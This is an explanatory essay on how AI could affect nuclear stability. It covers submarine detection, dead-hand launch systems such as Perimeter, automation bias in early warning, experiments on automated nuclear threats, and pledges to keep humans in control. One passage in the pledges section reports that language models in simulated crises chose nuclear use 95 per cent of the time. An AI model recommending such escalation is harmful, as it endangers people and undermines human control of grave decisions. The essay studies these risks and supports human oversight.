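Submarines are easier to hunt where they must pass through narrow waters. Horowitz and colleagues say that only Chinese and British submarines must do so to reach their main targets. China can hit the same targets with land-based mobile missiles, and Britain can send other forces to destroy or jam the sensors.

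### How a false belief could be dangerous

A government cannot easily check whether its submarines are still hidden, because an enemy that has learned to find them will keep quiet about it. Even if its advisers put the chance of such a breakthrough at just 10 per cent, hedging may look sensible, because the government could lose its entire deterrent if the breakthrough has happened and it does nothing.

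Some hedges, such as quieter submarines, more decoys or more missiles, are fairly safe but take years. In a crisis, a government can raise its alert level or give commanders advance authority to launch within hours, and Horowitz and colleagues worry most about these quick measures. The enemy sees the higher alert and may mistake it for preparation to attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, says some analysts also fear that small nuclear states will "go early and go massively" in a crisis before they lose their weapons.

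A military can also overrate its own AI surveillance, and Horowitz warned in 2026 that this may lead it to take more chances in a crisis. This could be the more dangerous mistake, because a leader who wrongly believes he can find every enemy submarine may attack, while one who wrongly fears for his own submarines may only put them on alert.

Secrecy makes both errors hard to correct. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data because states hide what modern submarines and the forces that hunt them can do. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. A foreign government has even less information for judging American claims.

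### Recent research on submarines

Most of the recent research supports Horowitz and colleagues. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening for a submarine's noise without sending out a signal) offered a real improvement, and an incremental one. He concluded that none of the technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. This conclusion does not cover submarines that are already noisy or easy to follow.

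Stefanick (2025) goes further and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that a navy can protect its submarines with the same technologies its enemy uses to hunt them, and that protection will probably improve faster. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise treats missiles and their hunters as evolving in response to each other, so a forecast that assumes only the hunters' technology will improve will exaggerate the danger.

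A September 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, took the opposite view. It predicted that AI would link many kinds of sensors and forecast where submarines will go, and that the oceans might become far more transparent by the 2030s. Physicists are also looking for signals other than sound. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea of detecting antineutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off. An earlier study for the American government had found this idea unpromising in the open ocean.

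China is trying to improve its own monitoring of the sea with underwater drones and a programme called Transparent Oceans. In March 2026 Horowitz told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had the ambition but "not yet the capacity" to challenge American power under water with such technologies. He called his conclusions tentative because little information is public. He was mainly concerned with American attack submarines, which would fight in a war over Taiwan. China could threaten some of these near its coast even if it could not find missile submarines in the deep ocean.

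### What faster AI progress changes

Horowitz admits that his reassurance depends on the pace of technology. In his 2026 article he wrote that the risks would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assumed. Respondents to the 2017 survey he relies on predicted, on average, that AI would be able to do mathematics research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. AI did it in nine years, sooner than even the earliest answer, and by late 2026 AI models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

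This is a serious problem for the timetable but a smaller one for the argument about submarines, because a better algorithm does not make radio waves travel further through seawater or put more energy into a battery. Sanchez also reached his reassuring conclusion by examining the sensors, and he reached it in August 2026, when AI was already far ahead of the 2017 forecasts.

Software can still weaken some of the obstacles. It helps most with classification, which means recognising a pattern in noisy data. The US Office of Naval Research has already tried to train algorithms to track submarines better than people can. Software could also make communication easier, because a drone that can interpret its own sonar only has to send a short message with a position instead of the raw recording. Horowitz and colleagues stressed in 2019 that nobody had shown how to control so many vehicles reliably,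 and better software might solve that problem too. Detection and the final approach would improve least, since they depend on sensors, batteries and speed.

The larger uncertainty is whether AI will speed up hardware research too. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI could automate most of the research and engineering behind a system for finding and destroying nuclear forces, and cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude. That would undermine the claim that nobody could afford enough drones to search the ocean. The post names only the United States and China as plausible attackers, and pimpale expects AI to automate much software and design work by the mid-2030s. Software work now looks likely to be automated sooner. But factories would still have to build the drones, and navies would have to test them at sea against an enemy that is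 changing its own methods.

AI would also help the defender's engineers, but they may not be able to use their ideas as quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that changes to strategic weapons generally take a very long time, so a state might be unable to keep up if AI greatly accelerated its enemy's research. A navy can update a drone's software in days, while a missile submarine takes years to build and serves for decades. This makes Stefanick's 20-year forecast much less certain than Sanchez's judgement about the near term.

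Mobile launchers on land are more vulnerable than submarines to fast progress in software. Satellites can watch the roads, and radio works normally without seawater in the way. One of the main obstacles is combining huge amounts of data quickly enough to follow every launcher, a kind of task AI does well. Camouflage, jamming and the time a weapon needs to arrive would still protect launchers in a country the size of Russia, but would protect North Korea's much less.

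## Which states would hand nuclear tasks to machines?

Horowitz and colleagues predict that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from automation. A state that fears for its missiles or submarines might automate its early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on vehicles that can patrol for longer, let weapons select some of their own targets, or automate part of the launch. The researchers do not expect any state to do all of this at once.

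Early warning can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and the prediction rests on which of these a state fears more. A state that can still retaliate after an attack loses little by waiting for proof, so it worries mainly about false alarms. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in the first strike worries more about a missed attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman, who found that American officials worry first about false alarms and Chinese officials about sensors that miss an attack.

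Let p be the probability that a warning is real, F the harm from reacting to a false alarm, and M the harm from failing to react to a real attack. Reacting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). Suppose, for illustration, that F is 10. For a state with well-hidden submarines, M might be only 1, so it should react only if it is more than 91 per cent sure. For a state with a few exposed missiles, M might be 30, so it should react if it is more than 25 per cent sure. The exposed state also has only minutes to react, which gives it a reason to hand more of these tasks to machines.

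But M is harder to determine than this suggests. Retaliation does not undo an attack, so a government gains little by firing once the enemy's missiles are on their way. It needs the enemy to expect retaliation before attacking. A vulnerable state may therefore want others to believe that it would react instantly, even if it does not want to do so.

### Soviet, Russian and American choices

The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand. Officers would switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would look for the light, radiation, shock waves and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, and the General Staff sent no order to halt within a set time (between about 15 minutes and an hour), the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers could launch rockets to fly over the country and transmit launch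 codes to the missile silos. A person still made the final decision, but it was a fairly junior officer outside the normal chain of command.

The Soviet motive fits the prediction. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter's effect on stability is less clear. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to reassure their own leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret, even though a secret system could not deter an attack. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, but it also removed safeguards against an accident.

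Some former officials said that the Soviet Union never put the system into service, while others said it was active. Depp and Scharre report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

The United States automated part of the same process. From 1968, once someone had activated it, a Strategic Air Command system could transmit launch orders even if the enemy then destroyed the command centres. But it only delivered an order that a person had already given, whereas Perimeter could transfer launch authority without such an order. The Soviet Union, the more fearful state, went further, as the prediction would suggest.

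The KGB's VRYAN program, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to forecast when Soviet leaders would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results strengthened those fears. In 1983 Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack. VRYAN supports the prediction, since insecure leaders turned to a machine for judgment. But it also shows that automation can make a state feel less secure, which the prediction leaves out.

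Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, is a more ambiguous case. President Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could help to neutralise their deterrent. That fear is the motive Horowitz and colleagues expect, but nobody outside Russia knows how much the weapon depends on AI. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade the forces hunting it, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple and fairly direct route.

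If Russia could not recall Poseidon, Russia and the United States might agree on a ceasefire while a nuclear strike was still on its way. At its reported maximum speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and about 57 from the Barents Sea. Horowitz and colleagues also think it would add little to Russia's deterrent, because it can reach only coastal targets. In his 2026 article, Horowitz still mentioned a controversy over whether the weapon exists, although Putin had announced a test in October 2025.

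The American decision to keep crews on nuclear bombers also fits the prediction, but it is a weak test. The Air Force planned the B-21 bomber to be able to fly without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of the Air Force's bombers, said he wanted people on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre note that this was one officer's view, not official policy. The United States trusts its submarines, so it has little need for nuclear drones, but an air force run by pilots might have made the same choice anyway.

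Horowitz names North Korea, and even Pakistan, as states that might be tempted to automate. The best evidence for this is North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, which calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. But the law does not mention machines, and North Korea could carry it out by giving officers advance authority to launch.

China could become the most useful test of this prediction. It has invested in AI to help its forces recognise a disarming attack, as a state that fears missing one would. But *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is also on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If the prediction is right, a larger and safer arsenal should make China less willing to take risks with automation, though it could make its rivals more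 willing. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from a nuclear order led by two powers to a more volatile one led by three, in which Washington and Moscow each have to consider two large arsenals besides their own.

### How readily do people defer to machines?

Keeping people in the process helps only if they still question the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered five American missile launches. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system rated its confidence in the warning "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he reported a malfunction to his superiors. According to Depp and Scharre, he was suspicious because five missiles were too few for a real attack and the ground radars had not detected any.

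Petrov was right. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, although his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Petrov's estimate of even odds is also well above the 25 per cent at which the exposed state in the calculation would react, so a commander who thought like that state could have accepted the estimate and still prepared to fire.

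The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 did trust their system, and Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". These cases show that some officers trust their systems and others don't, but not how common each response is.

In flight simulation experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

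Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overrate their understanding. The results suggest that giving nuclear forces a brief introduction to AI could be worse than giving them none.

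*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general population and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. This was the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The study also warns that decisions by senior commanders can cause an error even if no operator trusts the machine too much.

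Neither experiment could reproduce what Petrov faced, and training for such a moment is difficult. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so engineers cannot properly test a system meant to predict one. Officers may still come to trust it after years of good performance in peacetime. One remedy is to change what the screen displays. The Soviet satellites had measured a flash. If the screen had shown "flash" instead of "missile strike," Petrov would have interpreted the signal himself, but he would have needed more time.

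### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

In 2026 Horowitz proposed a model of how trust in a technology changes. At first people expect more of it than it can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After some failures, expectations fall while the technology keeps improving, and a trust gap opens. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. A nuclear state might likewise reject software that would have exposed a false alarm. With enough experience, people reach calibration, trusting the technology about as much as it deserves.

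Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because officers who slightly doubt a good algorithm will keep checking it. He accepts that not every technology follows this path and that people and organisations may differ.

The model suits tools that people use often enough to see the mistakes and adjust. Early-warning officers see false alarms but no real attacks, so they cannot learn from experience how often their system would miss one. Rapid progress in AI adds to the problem, because officers who have learned one algorithm's faults may have to start again with its replacement. Nuclear forces might therefore never reach calibration, or might wrongly think they had.

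Horowitz also cites regime type as an influence. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse a launch order or turn their weapons on the government. Machines would let an autocrat rely on fewer people. Horowitz acknowledges that an autocrat might also dislike giving power to a machine, but he expects distrust of people to matter more over time.

Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States cannot show whether vulnerability or regime type mattered, because the Soviet Union feared for its second strike and was also a dictatorship, while the United States is more secure and a democracy. A vulnerable democracy or a secure autocracy would be a better test. Horowitz says that militaries are at too early a stage with AI for anyone to make a strong empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability, "or even a weak one". His prediction about second-strike confidence is therefore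 based on reasoning, though it fits a few old cases.

### Could automation make nuclear threats more effective?

Besides acting out of fear, a state could automate retaliation, or claim to have done so, to frighten its enemies into giving way. Horowitz and colleagues doubted in 2019 that enemies would believe such a threat, because a government cannot easily show them what its software will do. They compared the problem to a game of chicken in which one driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know that the first can no longer turn.

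Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz returned to the question with three experiments in *Out of the Loop* (2025). They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, people kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

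The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Automation raised the average estimate of that probability by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat under human control. It also nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

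Schwartz and Horowitz had told these participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment without that wording, with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they gave the softer wording to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three versions. The average answers were:

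| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat no more believable than the one under human control, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they thought voters would be more willing to forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

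Making the threat explicit affected the politicians more than automating it did. In every version with an explicit threat, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they also read that intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The experiments therefore show what might happen if the target believed the system was active, but they don't resolve the doubt raised in 2019 about whether the target would believe it.

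In their 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz take up that doubt. A government will not share its source code, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to bluff. They reply that leaders who announce such a system stake their reputations on it, that spies may find evidence of it, and that recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible. They also think a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make an enemy hesitate. This is plausible, but it helps bluffers as much as governments that have automated a launch, and a state that can frighten its enemies with a false claim doesn't need to take the risk of a real system.

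Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest." They expect most leaders not to automate nuclear use, and they oppose NATO countries doing so. Still, their argument widens the group of states to worry about. A country with a secure arsenal might also try automated threats if it were losing a conventional war, although the original prediction would not single it out.

### What the pledges cover

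The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review pledges to keep a human in the loop for whatever is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Because the pledge includes informing the president, it also covers warning and intelligence, but it does not define "critical". Depp and Scharre asked in 2024 whether an officer could pass on an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or would have to understand the data and form a judgment. Current AI could give alarming advice. In a study at King's College London, language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

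Depp and Scharre also wanted the Pentagon to reject dead-hand systems explicitly and to keep nuclear weapons off drones that return from patrol. Drones can stray after losing contact with their operators, as a small Army drone did in 2017 when it flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver. Depp and Scharre suggested that two independent algorithms trained on different data check each other, much as the United States already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack.

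By June 2026 their concern was less urgent. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. The military had also used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. These priorities fit the 2019 expectation that AI would enter conventional forces first, but intelligence software can still influence what a president hears in a nuclear crisis.

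They saw "modest progress" on international commitments, chiefly because Presidents Biden and Xi stated in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, describes its scope in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as the authorisation and execution of launches. The statement is therefore narrower than the American pledge and leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning and in advice to leaders.

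Both commitments appear to stand. Horowitz cited the American pledge as current policy in spring 2026, and that August he and Schwartz still described the understanding with China as an informal agreement. A new posture review could replace the American pledge, which is one reason Depp and Scharre favoured a law. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

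Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second strike to be the least willing to sign such agreements, because they have the most to gain from an automatic trigger. Schwartz and Horowitz would like a binding treaty against automated launch, though they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.
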